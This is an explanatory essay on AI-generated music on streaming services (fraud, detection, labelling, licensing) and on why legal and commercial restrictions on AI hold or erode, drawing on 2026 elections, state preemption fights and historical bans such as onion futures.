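| April 2025 | 20,000 | 18% | 91,000 |
| November 2025 | 50,000 | 34% | 97,000 |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% | 95,000 |
| June 2026 | 90,000 | Over 50% on peak days | About 90,000 |

The last column hardly moves, so AI songs seem to have come on top of human ones instead of replacing them. (It also includes any AI songs that the detector missed.)

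Few people listen to AI-generated songs on Deezer, where they account for 1–3% of streams. Up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025, compared with 8% across the whole catalogue. If the 85% still holds, genuine listening to AI songs is less than half a percent of all streams. Deezer attributes the small audience to its policy of never recommending these songs. But listeners might ignore most of them anyway, and the figure is weak evidence about services that do recommend them. Deezer also sells its detector to other companies, and reporting many uploads and few listeners helps it advertise that product.

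The fraud works by having bots play songs to collect royalties. As WIPO explains, a service pays royalties from a limited pool, so fake plays take money from everyone else. A million plays of one song are conspicuous, but 100 plays each of 10,000 songs attract much less attention, and AI can supply the songs. The Decoder reports that a North Carolina man pleaded guilty to collecting more than $8 million with hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs.

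Keeping AI songs out would still leave most of the fraud in place. Based on Deezer's figures, fake plays of AI songs make up at most about 2.6% of all streams, or roughly a third of the 8% that are fraudulent. A rule aimed at fraud can do more. On Spotify a song earns nothing until it reaches 1,000 streams, so the 10,000 songs with 100 plays each would make no money there, whether people or AI made them.

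### What listeners can hear

Services can't count on listeners to spot AI songs. In October 2025, the polling firm Ipsos surveyed 9,000 adults aged 18 to 65 online in eight countries for Deezer. Respondents heard three tracks, two of them AI-generated, and had to decide which were AI-generated and which was not. Deezer reports that 97% failed. TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can’t tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025) adds that all three tracks were rock, and that the human one came from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy.

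Someone who tossed a coin for each track would get all three right one time in eight, so the 97% failure rate is much worse than guessing. Perhaps many participants made the same mistake, such as taking a smooth AI vocal for a real one, or perhaps "don't know" counted as a failure. Deezer doesn't explain the scoring. If a single mistake was enough to fail, then a person who recognised both AI tracks but had doubts about Juicy Lucy was counted as unable to tell the difference. The test shows that AI songs can fool people, but three rock tracks can't show how often this happens across all music.

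When Ipsos repeated the survey for Deezer in 2026, labelling AI music had much wider support than excluding it. Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, reports that 80% wanted labels on AI-assisted music as well as fully AI-generated music, and that 60% wanted fully AI-generated songs kept out of the main charts, up from 52% a year earlier. Only 41% of streaming users wanted to filter such songs out of their own service, and 61% would listen to one out of curiosity.

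Three quarters of streaming users thought their playlists contained no fully AI-generated music. Among 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October, 57% already had at least one such track. These are different groups, and one track in a library of thousands isn't much, but the figures suggest that many listeners have AI music without knowing it.

### One song under four rules

In January 2026 the most popular song on Spotify in Sweden was *Jag vet, du är inte min* ("I know, you're not mine"), a folk-pop ballad by a singer called Jacub. Journalists noticed that Jacub had no tour dates and no significant social media profile. One of them, Emanuel Karlsten, looked up the song's registration at STIM, Sweden's music rights society. Music Business Worldwide's *AI-created track blocked from Sweden’s Official Charts* reports that he found five authors, four of them connected to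 the Danish music publisher Stellar. The makers replied that experienced songwriters had spent many late nights on the music and had used AI only as an aid. IFPI Sweden, the industry body that compiles the official chart, excluded the song anyway.

Three music services have rules that draw the line in other places.

| | What it restricts | Who checks | Mixed work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish official chart | Excludes songs that are "mainly AI-generated" | IFPI Sweden, in this case after a journalist's investigation | Eligible if AI did less than that |
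| Bandcamp | Bans music made "wholly or in substantial part" by AI, and AI imitations of other artists | Users report songs and staff review them | Allowed if AI's part is not substantial |
| Deezer | Labels fully AI-generated music and keeps it out of recommendations, playlists by its editors, and charts | Deezer's own detector | No restriction on AI-assisted songs |
| Spotify | Puts a badge on AI-generated artist identities and leaves them out of recommendations by default | Artists declare themselves, and staff review other profiles with the help of AI tools | A real artist may use AI without getting a badge |

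Bandcamp, where fans buy music directly from musicians, has the strictest rule. CMS's *AI-Generated Music* (2026) dates the ban to January 2026. It covers "substantial" use of AI, which is hard to judge because musicians also use AI for small jobs like cleaning up a recording or suggesting chords, as Ars Technica's *Bandcamp bans purely AI-generated music from its platform* (2026) points out. Bandcamp therefore reserves the right to remove music "on suspicion of being AI generated", according to Blunt Magazine. This means the company doesn't have to prove anything, but it may mistakenly remove the work of a human musician with an unusual sound.

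Deezer leaves AI songs on the service but makes them hard to come across. It plans to add a switch in December that hides fully AI-generated songs from a listener's search results. The Straits Times' *Deezer to launch AI music filter as survey finds user demand* reports that the switch won't affect AI-assisted songs, which Deezer's chief executive, Alexis Lanternier, said were harder to detect. Since July, Deezer's policy has also been to delete AI tracks used for fraud or unplayed for six months. Lanternier thinks genuine plays of AI songs should still earn royalties, while Tidal, another service, pays none for songs made entirely by AI.

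Spotify's badge, which appeared in September 2026, is "about the artist's public identity, not about how the music was made", the company says in Michigan Public's *Spotify will now label AI creators posing as human artists* (2026). Jacub would presumably get one, but a real singer who released the same recording under her own name would not, even if she had put less work into it than Jacub's makers say they did. Artists who get a badge can appeal, according to Music Week's *Spotify to flag AI-generated artists with new 'AI Persona' badge*. For individual songs, Spotify relies on AI Credits, where artists can say which parts AI made.

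Spotify also has rules against "slop and spam", which it identifies partly from what listeners skip and how people upload. It combines these signals with software that detects AI, according to Mediasat's *Spotify pulls over 50 million AI slop tracks from recommendations* (2026). Like a market circuit breaker that responds to prices, such a rule can act on the harm without settling what caused it, but it does little for a listener who wants no AI music at all. Engadget's *Spotify is dancing around its AI 'slop and spam' problem* (2026) complains that the 50 million tracks pulled from recommendations are still on the service, and that Breaking Rust, an act widely believed to be AI-generated, has around 700,000 monthly listeners.

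The Swedish chart had an easier task than any of the services. A chart has few places, and a number one song attracts journalists who will check its registration records. No one can investigate 90,000 uploads a day this way. Even for a hit, the records showed who had registered the song but not how much of it AI had made, which was the point in dispute. Billboard, which compiles the main American charts, avoids that dispute by admitting any song with enough sales, streams and airplay. MyJoyOnline's *Song banned from Swedish charts for being AI creation* (2026) contrasts the two approaches. Billboard uses Deezer's detector to identify which of its charting songs are AI-generated.

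### How detectors work

Deezer's detector looks for traces that AI music generators leave in the sound. CD-quality audio has 44,100 numbers a second for each channel. A generator usually works with a much more compact version of the song and expands it in steps. In *A Fourier Explanation of AI-Music Artifacts* (2025), Darius Afchar and colleagues at Deezer showed mathematically that a common method of expansion leaves small peaks at regular frequencies. For example, expanding 11,025 numbers a second to 44,100 tends to leave a peak at 11,025 hertz, normally too faint for a listener to notice. Real recordings rarely contain such a pattern. The positions of the peaks depend on the generator's design, so the detector can often tell which generator made a song.

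A detector can therefore miss songs from a new generator, which may expand its output in different steps and leave its peaks somewhere else. Wendel (2026), in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, says that Deezer can add almost any generator to its detector once it has examples of the generator's output, and has made progress in detecting generators it has no examples from. Until it has those examples, songs from a new generator are more likely to get through.

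Editing the audio can cause the same problem. If an uploader speeds a song up by 5%, the peak at 11,025 hertz moves to about 11,576. A developer can also train the detector on altered copies, but uploaders can try other alterations. Afchar, Gabriel Meseguer-Brocal and Romain Hennequin warned about both weaknesses in *AI-Generated Music Detection and its Challenges* (2025), after building a detector that was right 99.8% of the time in their own tests. Spotify expects detection to get harder as generators improve.

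Songs made partly with AI are the hardest to keep out. When a generated voice is laid over a real guitar, the traces that detectors look for are mixed with ordinary sound, and the service still has to decide how much AI is too much. If a band asks a generator for a song and records it again with its own instruments, the traces disappear, because they were in the audio and not in the tune. According to The Decoder, a Rolling Stone investigation found that top producers and songwriters use AI generators quietly because they fear a public backlash. Exclusion by detection therefore mostly affects people who upload a generator's output unchanged, rather than professionals who can pay musicians to replay it.

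### What the errors add up to

Even a good detector makes many mistakes at this scale. Suppose a service receives 100,000 songs a day, 40% of them made by AI. A detector that catches 99% of the AI songs and wrongly flags 1% of the human ones will let 400 AI songs through and flag 600 human ones each day. The first three rows of the table use invented figures, and the last uses the error rates Deezer claims.

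| Share of uploads made by AI | AI songs caught | Human songs wrongly flagged | AI songs missed per day | Human songs flagged per day | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 99% | 1% | 400 | 600 | 1.5% |
| 40% | 90% | 1% | 4,000 | 600 | 1.6% |
| 2% | 99% | 1% | 20 | 980 | 33% |
| 50% | 99.8% | 0.01% | 100 | 5 | 0.01% |

A detector that catches 90% of AI songs lets through ten times as many as one that catches 99%, but it mislabels no more human songs if both flag human work at the same rate. At 600 a day, either detector would mislabel about 219,000 human songs a year.

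Almost all the flags in the first two rows are still right because AI songs are common, whereas most of the bank's flags were wrong because few of its customers were AI agents. A successful ban could remove this advantage for music services. If it persuaded most people to stop uploading AI songs, so that only 2% of uploads were AI-made, a third of the flags would fall on human musicians, even though the detector was no worse.

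Deezer's claimed error rates are much lower than the invented ones. The company says it misses about 2 AI tracks in 1,000 and wrongly flags fewer than 1 human track in 10,000. It also labels whole albums instead of single tracks to reduce errors, though this probably works poorly for an album with one AI song and nine human ones. The error rates are Deezer's own figures, and a detector's record on ordinary uploads doesn't show how well it would work against people who had studied it and were trying to evade it.

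The harm from wrongly flagging a musician's work as AI-generated depends on the penalty. On Deezer she loses recommendations, which is serious for an unknown musician, while on Bandcamp she can lose the means to sell her album. She could defend herself with early drafts or the separate recordings of each instrument, if she kept them.

### Marks attached when a song is made

A provenance mark is a record of a song's origin that the generator adds when it creates the audio, unlike the unintended traces that detectors look for. It can be a digitally signed note in the file, as in the C2PA standard, or a watermark in the sound itself, such as Google's SynthID. The note can carry more detail, including which parts AI made, but converting the file to another format may remove it. A watermark is harder to remove, though enough editing may damage it.

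Relying on marks would rarely lead to false accusations, since a human recording is extremely unlikely to contain a valid mark by accident. Marks could also help with songs that combine human and AI work, if the software recorded each use of AI. But marking works only for generators whose developers cooperate. The EU's AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic audio, yet a person can run an open model at home and switch the marking off. Services would therefore still need detectors for unmarked songs, which might be human or AI-generated.

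AI Credits and Apple Music's labels are weaker than marks because they depend on the uploader's honesty, as labels on political advertisements do. According to Absolute Label Services' *How Spotify & Apple Music Are Increasing AI Transparency* (2026), Apple expects record labels and distributors to add a label when AI played a "material role" in making the music. Artists send Spotify tens of thousands of credits a day, so some people do disclose their use of AI, but people committing fraud presumably don't.

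A service can also label human artists. More than 300,000 artists have a "Verified by Spotify" badge, which indicates that a real person is behind the music but doesn't show that the person played it. A label on the recording itself would have a similar weakness, because someone could play an AI song through a loudspeaker and record it with a microphone that certifies its recordings as real.

### From lawsuits to licences

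In June 2024 the three largest record companies, Universal, Sony and Warner, sued Suno and Udio, the best-known music generators, for copying recordings to train their models. Universal settled with Udio in October 2025. Warner settled with both companies the following month.

The settlements with Udio and Suno treat users' songs differently. Udio stopped letting users download their songs and agreed to build a licensed service, planned for 2026, that will keep whatever people make on the service. Suno agreed to replace its models with licensed ones in 2026, but paying users could still download a limited number of songs. Warner said its artists would choose whether to let people use their voices and compositions to make songs. Universal and Sony were still suing Suno when Warner settled.

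The change gives a record company a reason to tolerate some AI music. In an invented example, a service shares out $100 million in royalties and AI songs take 2% of the plays that count. A record company with 30% of the remaining plays would receive $29.4 million instead of $30 million. If AI companies pay it more than $600,000 for licences, it earns more than it would without the AI songs. An independent singer also loses 2% of her income from the service, but gets nothing back unless AI companies pay her for a licence too. Musicians and record companies may therefore want different rules. STIM launched a collective licence in September 2025 that could give smaller songwriters a share, since AI companies pay royalties under it for training on its members' work.

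Mediasat reported in October 2026 that Universal is working with Spotify and the independent music company Believe on a tool for making remixes with AI. Spotify is therefore helping to produce AI music while keeping AI artists out of its recommendations. The two policies are consistent if the aim is to make sure that known artists get paid, but then what matters is whether music is licensed, and a good deal of AI music is allowed.

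A closed service like the one Udio promised can enforce that line without a detector, because its songs can't be taken out and uploaded to Deezer. But a song downloaded from Suno can be uploaded elsewhere, and if it carries no mark, the service that receives it has to rely on the sound alone. Even a detector that recognises Suno's output may not show whether the uploader had the right to upload the song.

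## Why do restrictions give way to commercial pressure, and when do they hold?

Warner stopped suing Suno and Udio once it could earn money by licensing music to them. Other restrictions on AI also weaken because somebody profits from breaking them or agreeing to relax them. This can happen even when every company involved would be better off if the rule held.

### Ten firms and a fine

Suppose that ten trading firms are deciding whether to use AI agents. The agents earn a firm $3 million a year, but they also make the market less stable, so each firm that uses them costs all ten firms, including itself, $1 million. If $n$ firms use agents, each firm's result in millions of dollars is

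$$\text{user: } 3-n, \qquad \text{abstainer: } -n.$$

| Other firms using agents | Result if this firm uses them | Result if it abstains |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | −2 | −4 |
| 9 | −7 | −9 |

A firm's payoff is always 2 higher if it uses agents than if it abstains, so every firm uses them and ends up at −7. If they had all abstained, none would have lost anything.

This is a collective action problem. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), a preliminary working paper, lists five conditions for one: there are several independent actors, each can act in a way that harms the others, doing so is each actor's best option whatever the others do, everyone would be better off if nobody did it, and restraint is hard to enforce. Dasdan wrote the paper with help from AI and offers this as an example of the pressure he describes.

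A pledge by a few firms helps a little. If four abstain while six use agents, the four lose 6 each instead of the 7 they would lose without the pledge. But the six lose only 3 each, and any of the four could cut its own loss from 6 to 4 by breaking the pledge. Firms that deal with each other for years can sometimes sustain a pledge by punishing whoever breaks it, but they have to know who broke it, and AI use is often hard to detect.

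All ten firms would therefore gain from a ban that somebody enforced. If $F$ is the fine and $p$ the chance of detection, the ban deters a firm only when

$$pF > 2.$$

With a 10% chance of detection, the fine must exceed $20 million, nearly seven times what the agents earn. With a 1% chance, it must exceed $200 million. A firm worth $15 million can't pay either fine, so no fine will deter it unless the chance of detection is above 13%.

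Suppose the damage falls on the public instead, and each firm that uses agents costs the public $10 million. Each firm then keeps its full $3 million gain whatever the others do, so with a 10% chance of detection, the fine has to exceed $30 million to deter it. More importantly, the firms no longer share an interest in restraint, and together they could spend almost $30 million a year fighting the ban and still come out ahead. The public loses $100 million, but spread over a million people that is $100 each, and few people would go to a hearing over $100. The economist Mancur Olson used this kind of reasoning in 1965 to explain why small groups with a lot at stake often organise better than large groups with more to lose in total.

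Real cases fall between these two. Herding can hurt trading firms as well as their customers, so the firms may accept a circuit breaker. A studio that casts a synthetic performer bears very little of the harm, and the actors' union had to press for a rule.

### Money in the 2026 elections

The AI industry has organised much as the second version of the model predicts. Leading the Future is a political group that wants light national regulation of AI. As a super PAC, it may raise and spend unlimited money on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Its donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*.

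The group's main target was Alex Bores, a New York state legislator running for Congress. He had sponsored the RAISE Act, which requires large AI developers to disclose their safety protocols and report serious misuse. In *Alex Bores*, an article for The Nation, Bores wrote that the group's founders had said they wanted to "make an example" of him. An affiliate of Leading the Future spent over $8 million against him in a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June 2026. With most votes counted, he had lost 39% to 35%.

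It isn't clear that the money spent against Alex Bores caused his defeat. Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics* notes that super PACs supporting him, mostly concerned with AI safety, spent more than $19 million. His opponent, Micah Lasher, had the endorsement of the district's long-serving congressman and at least $10 million from Michael Bloomberg. Bores's chance of winning on the prediction market Kalshi rose from 10% when Leading the Future entered the race to 31% the day before the vote, perhaps because the attacks had brought him national press coverage.

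The spending could still work by frightening other politicians, and nobody can count the bills that legislators decided not to introduce. Bores's law was fairly mild. If a rule about disclosure and reporting attracted $8 million in opposition spending, a ban on a profitable use of AI would probably attract more.

The main group on the other side, Public First, supports stricter regulation and gets much of its money from the AI company Anthropic. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports both groups' results in November.

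| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress backed | 48 | 17 |
| Winners among them | 41, with two races uncalled | 10 |

Leading the Future's better record is weak evidence of its influence, because many of its candidates were in safe seats. The group also spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the incoming governor of Florida, only for him to come out in favour of state regulation of AI. Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million after OpenAI employees objected to the campaign against Bores.

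Public First's money doesn't show that companies want restrictions either. An AI company may support regulation out of conviction, or because it expects the rules to cost its rivals more, and its donations look the same in both cases.

Voters were a stronger counterweight. In NBC's exit poll, two thirds said AI would do society more harm than good. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) describes several Democrats who won by campaigning against data centres. One was Sherrod Brown of Ohio, who had lost his Senate seat in 2024 after the cryptocurrency industry spent more than $40 million against him. The diffuse public in Olson's argument can evidently organise when it is angry enough, though people notice a nearby data centre much more easily than an algorithm in a stock exchange.

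Industry money is more effective at blocking laws than at passing them. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, where the Democrats will have 56 seats, so opponents of a new restriction need only 41 senators on their side. They could also hope for a presidential veto.

### Overriding the states

Companies that lose in a state legislature can ask the federal government to override state or local law with national law, which is called preemption. In 2025 Republicans in Congress put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into a budget bill. The moratorium could have blocked many of the laws on election deepfakes. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

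In December 2025, President Trump tried to limit state AI laws by executive order. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), created a Justice Department task force whose only job is to challenge those laws. It also told officials to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws, and to consider attaching similar conditions to other grants.

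An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the task force has to persuade a court, and the grants work only if a legislature responds to them. The order also asked for a proposal to Congress that would leave in place state laws on child safety and on a state government's own use of AI. Even if Congress had passed that proposal, a state could still have kept AI out of its own offices.

Colorado was the first to retreat, from a 2024 law that required developers and users of AI to prevent discrimination in important decisions such as hiring. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April 2026, and two weeks later the Justice Department moved to join the case, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law*. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that in May,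 before any court had ruled, the governor signed a weaker replacement based on giving people notice. Colorado had already postponed the original law once, so the lawsuit may only have sped up its replacement.

Minnesota's law is much closer to an exclusion, and it has held so far. It bans AI tools that undress people in pictures, with a penalty of $500,000 for each violation. xAI challenged this law too, with the Justice Department's support (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). In September a judge refused to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm (AI Challenge Watch, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*). The ruling leaves open whether the ban is constitutional, and xAI has appealed.

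The industry's argument for a single national rule has some merit. States introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, says that conflicting requirements burden small companies most and may lead some services to leave a state (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). That is plausible, since a large company can spread its legal costs over more customers. CCIA's claim that preemption would save the federal government $600 billion by 2035 is much weaker. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions about how fast AI will spread.

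Proposals in Congress to override state AI laws have become narrower. A draft from June 2026 would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would stop states from adding certain duties for developers of the largest models, but would not affect their rules for the people and companies that use AI. One of its two sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, is now rewriting it to override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Her Republican co-sponsor has not agreed to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

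PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* reports that governors of both parties also want to keep their authority over how people use AI. A state ban on AI in a particular role would therefore probably survive the bills now in Congress, though it could still face a lawsuit like xAI's. Section 230, an older federal law, may be the greater obstacle, since it has already blocked California's attempt to make platforms remove deepfakes.

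### The cost of going back

Restrictions also become harder to enforce once people rely on what they restrict. Suppose one of the ten firms has used agents for years and has let its human traders go, and rehiring them would cost $5 million. In the first year of a ban, the firm would gain $7 million more by continuing to use agents than by stopping. With a 10% chance of detection, the fine would have to exceed $70 million to deter it, compared with $20 million before it let the traders go.

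Barnett (2026) makes a related argument about whole societies in *The Closing Window*. He argues that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development partly because restraint will seem to require greater sacrifices as the economy, armed forces and daily life come to depend on AI systems. Investors will also have put money into data centres on the assumption that progress continues. He considers this dependence difficult to reverse, but thinks governments could still reverse the political influence of AI companies. These are his judgements, and the paper doesn't measure either.

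Barnett wants to limit what people give up by letting them keep using existing systems while governments stop the training of more dangerous ones. An exclusion that bans an existing use can't do this, so dependence should be an even bigger problem for exclusions than for the limits on development he has in mind.

Legislators often exempt AI systems already in use, as the EU did for credit-scoring systems that are on the market before its rules take effect. Such exemptions make a law easier to pass, but they also reward companies for adopting AI while the legislature is still debating.

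### Supply from abroad

A national restriction may only move the activity to another country. Sweden taxed share trades from 1984 and doubled the rate in 1986. Steven Umlauf (1993) found that 60% of trading in the 11 most active Swedish shares then moved to London. Sweden abolished the tax in 1991. Trading could also move abroad if one country kept AI agents off its exchange and the agents were as profitable as their makers hope.

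Britain has taxed share purchases for much longer without losing its market. Its tax applies to shares in British companies wherever they are traded, and a buyer who hasn't paid it can have trouble registering as the owner. Trading in New York therefore doesn't avoid the British tax, whereas trading in London instead of Stockholm was enough to avoid the Swedish one. A restriction on AI would also last longer if it applied to something that can't easily be moved abroad, such as a company's share register, a place on the ballot or a broadcasting licence.

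Openly released models cause a different problem, because anyone can download them. Barnett notes that training a leading model may take 10,000 or more specialised chips, but a small cluster with a few of them can run it afterwards. The best open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable hard drive. Once thousands of people have copies, a government can't realistically recall them, and the developer can't enforce conditions on their use.

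Open models seriously weaken rules that make developers responsible for how people use their models, but they matter less when a rule is enforced at the point of entry. A stock exchange that refuses orders from AI agents doesn't need to know who built the model or where it runs, although it still has to recognise the agent. Open models therefore weaken restrictions most in places with no point of entry, such as social media.

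### Restrictions that protect incumbents

So far the pressure to weaken restrictions has come from companies that want to use AI. Other businesses have commercial reasons to support restrictions, because AI competes with them.

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, warns that AI threatens some of the most powerful interest groups in American politics, including financial firms, lawyers, doctors, universities and media companies. If Congress created a central AI regulator, these groups could lobby it for rules that make AI slower or less useful. For example, a rule could require a licensed human professional to review any AI output that competes with the profession's work, as in a Nevada bill that Ball cites. Such a human approval rule would guarantee the professionals an income whether or not their reviews caught any mistakes.

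Some restrictions benefit the people who impose or support them. Large banks block outside AI agents that might move their customers' idle deposits, and a sitting politician who votes to ban deepfakes of candidates gains some protection from mockery. Actors' and writers' unions openly say they are defending their members' work. As a result, consumers could earn less interest on their savings or miss out on films that are too expensive to make.

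However, a selfish motive doesn't make a restriction wrong. The banks also have real security concerns, and by Kulveit and colleagues' argument, the public has its own reason to keep people in work. A better test is whether the incumbents accept the restriction for themselves. An actors' union that keeps synthetic performers out of films is at least keeping the work for humans, while a bank that blocks other companies' AI but offers its own is mainly keeping out competitors.

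Ball accepts some rules on how people use AI, though he thinks they easily become burdensome. He argues that weighing an industry's interests against the public's is a political decision, so elected legislators should make it openly instead of leaving it to a supposedly technical agency. A ban that a legislature passed after a public debate would meet that objection, even if it favoured incumbents.

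### Onions, records and elections

Three older restrictions suggest that exclusion doesn't always fail in the end, despite the common claim that people will find a way around any rule that costs them money.

In 1955 two traders, Sam Siegel and Vincent Kosuga, gained control of nearly all the onions in Chicago. They used futures, which are contracts to buy or sell at a fixed price on a later date, to bet that the price would fall, and then flooded the market. A 50-pound bag that had cost $2.75 in August sold for 10 cents the following March, less than the empty bag was worth. Growers were furious, and in 1958 Congress banned futures trading in onions. Onion futures had been among the busiest contracts on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange. The exchange challenged the ban in court and lost, and the ban is still in force.

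The ban on onion futures lasted even though the maximum fine was only $5,000. A futures market needs a public place to trade, so an exchange could hardly have offered onion futures in secret. In the model's terms, the chance of detection was close to 100%, and an exchange that openly broke the law would have risked much more than the fine. Farmers could still agree privately to sell next year's crop at a fixed price, so those with a real need had a legal alternative. It is less clear whether the ban did any good, because economists have disagreed about its effect on onion prices.

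The musicians' recording ban ended very differently. In August 1942 the American Federation of Musicians, led by James Petrillo, stopped its members from making records, because radio stations and jukeboxes were playing records in place of live bands. The record companies sold old recordings and made new ones of singers backed by choirs, since most singers weren't in the union. Decca gave in after 13 months and was soon recording the cast of *Oklahoma!*, while its biggest rivals, RCA Victor and Columbia, had no musicians until they settled in November 1944. The companies agreed to pay a royalty on their records into a union fund, which hired musicians to give free concerts, but records continued to replace live bands.

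Petrillo had leverage because nobody could make a new dance record without a band. AI music companies need musicians mainly for recordings to train on, and they already have many, so a recording strike today would probably win less.

A court weakened the third restriction. American regulators had long kept election betting small, for example by letting a university run a market in which nobody could stake more than $500. A 2010 law allowed the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) to block contracts that involve "gaming" and are against the public interest. In 2023 it used this power to stop Kalshi from offering contracts on which party would control Congress. Kalshi sued, and in September 2024 Judge Jia Cobb ruled that an election is not a game, so the contracts didn't involve gaming. Within weeks, Kalshi was taking bets on the presidential election. The CFTC, under new leadership,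 dropped its appeal in May 2025.

By then, some Americans were reportedly already evading the restriction by disguising their location to use Polymarket, an offshore site. Polymarket had paid a $1.4 million penalty in 2022 and agreed to keep Americans out. Its customers traded more than $3 billion on the 2024 presidential race.

| | Onion futures | Musicians' recording ban | Limits on election betting |
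|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | One named crop | Clear, but left out singers | "Gaming", which the law didn't define |
| Gatekeepers | A few futures exchanges | One union | US exchanges, but not offshore sites |
| Profit from evasion | Low | High for the first company to settle | High |
| Enforcer's interest | Growers wanted the ban, and enforcing it cost the regulator little | The union gained by selling permission | New leaders at the CFTC chose not to defend it |
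| Result | Still in force | Payments, but no fewer records | Much weaker since 2024 |

Three cases are too few to show which of these differences mattered most. The onion ban was also easier to keep because traders could move on to other goods, such as pork bellies, from which the Chicago Mercantile Exchange did very well.

However, the clarity of the boundary seems to matter a great deal, because the CFTC now regulates both onion and election contracts. Congress banned onion futures by name, so judges don't have to interpret what the ban covers. In 2010, at the film industry's urging, Congress added futures on box-office receipts to the same ban. Exchanges have since offered contracts on films' review scores instead, so even a clear ban can leave similar contracts outside it. A rule that an acting prize must go to a human is nearly as clear as the onion ban, while Bandcamp's rule against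 "substantial" use of AI is about as open to dispute as "gaming" was.

Gatekeepers are harder to create by legislation. A stock exchange, an election authority or a film academy can refuse an entry, and there are only a few of each. But nobody has to apply to post a video, and a music distributor that turned away AI songs would lose the fees to one that didn't. A legislature can turn video platforms and music distributors into gatekeepers by holding them responsible for what they let through, but these companies will then join the lobbying against the rule.

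The profit from evasion varies just as much. A songwriter who hides her use of AI from the Swedish chart gains one hit at most, and may lose it if a journalist checks. A fund that secretly lets an AI agent choose its trades could profit from it every day for years. People therefore have the most reason to evade the restrictions that would matter most to the economy.

Even an enforcer that is willing at first may later give up. The musicians' union enforced its ban for two years, even after President Roosevelt asked it to stop, and then exchanged it for royalties. Record companies are making a similar exchange with AI music generators. States that license and tax bookmakers have kept fighting Kalshi since the CFTC gave up. In 2025, Nevada and Massachusetts both took action against its sports contracts, which compete with the businesses they tax. A legislature that wants a restriction on AI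 to last could give the right to sue to the people who lose when someone breaks it, such as an actor whose part went to a synthetic performer. She would have a good reason to enforce the rule, though the studio could still pay her to drop the case.
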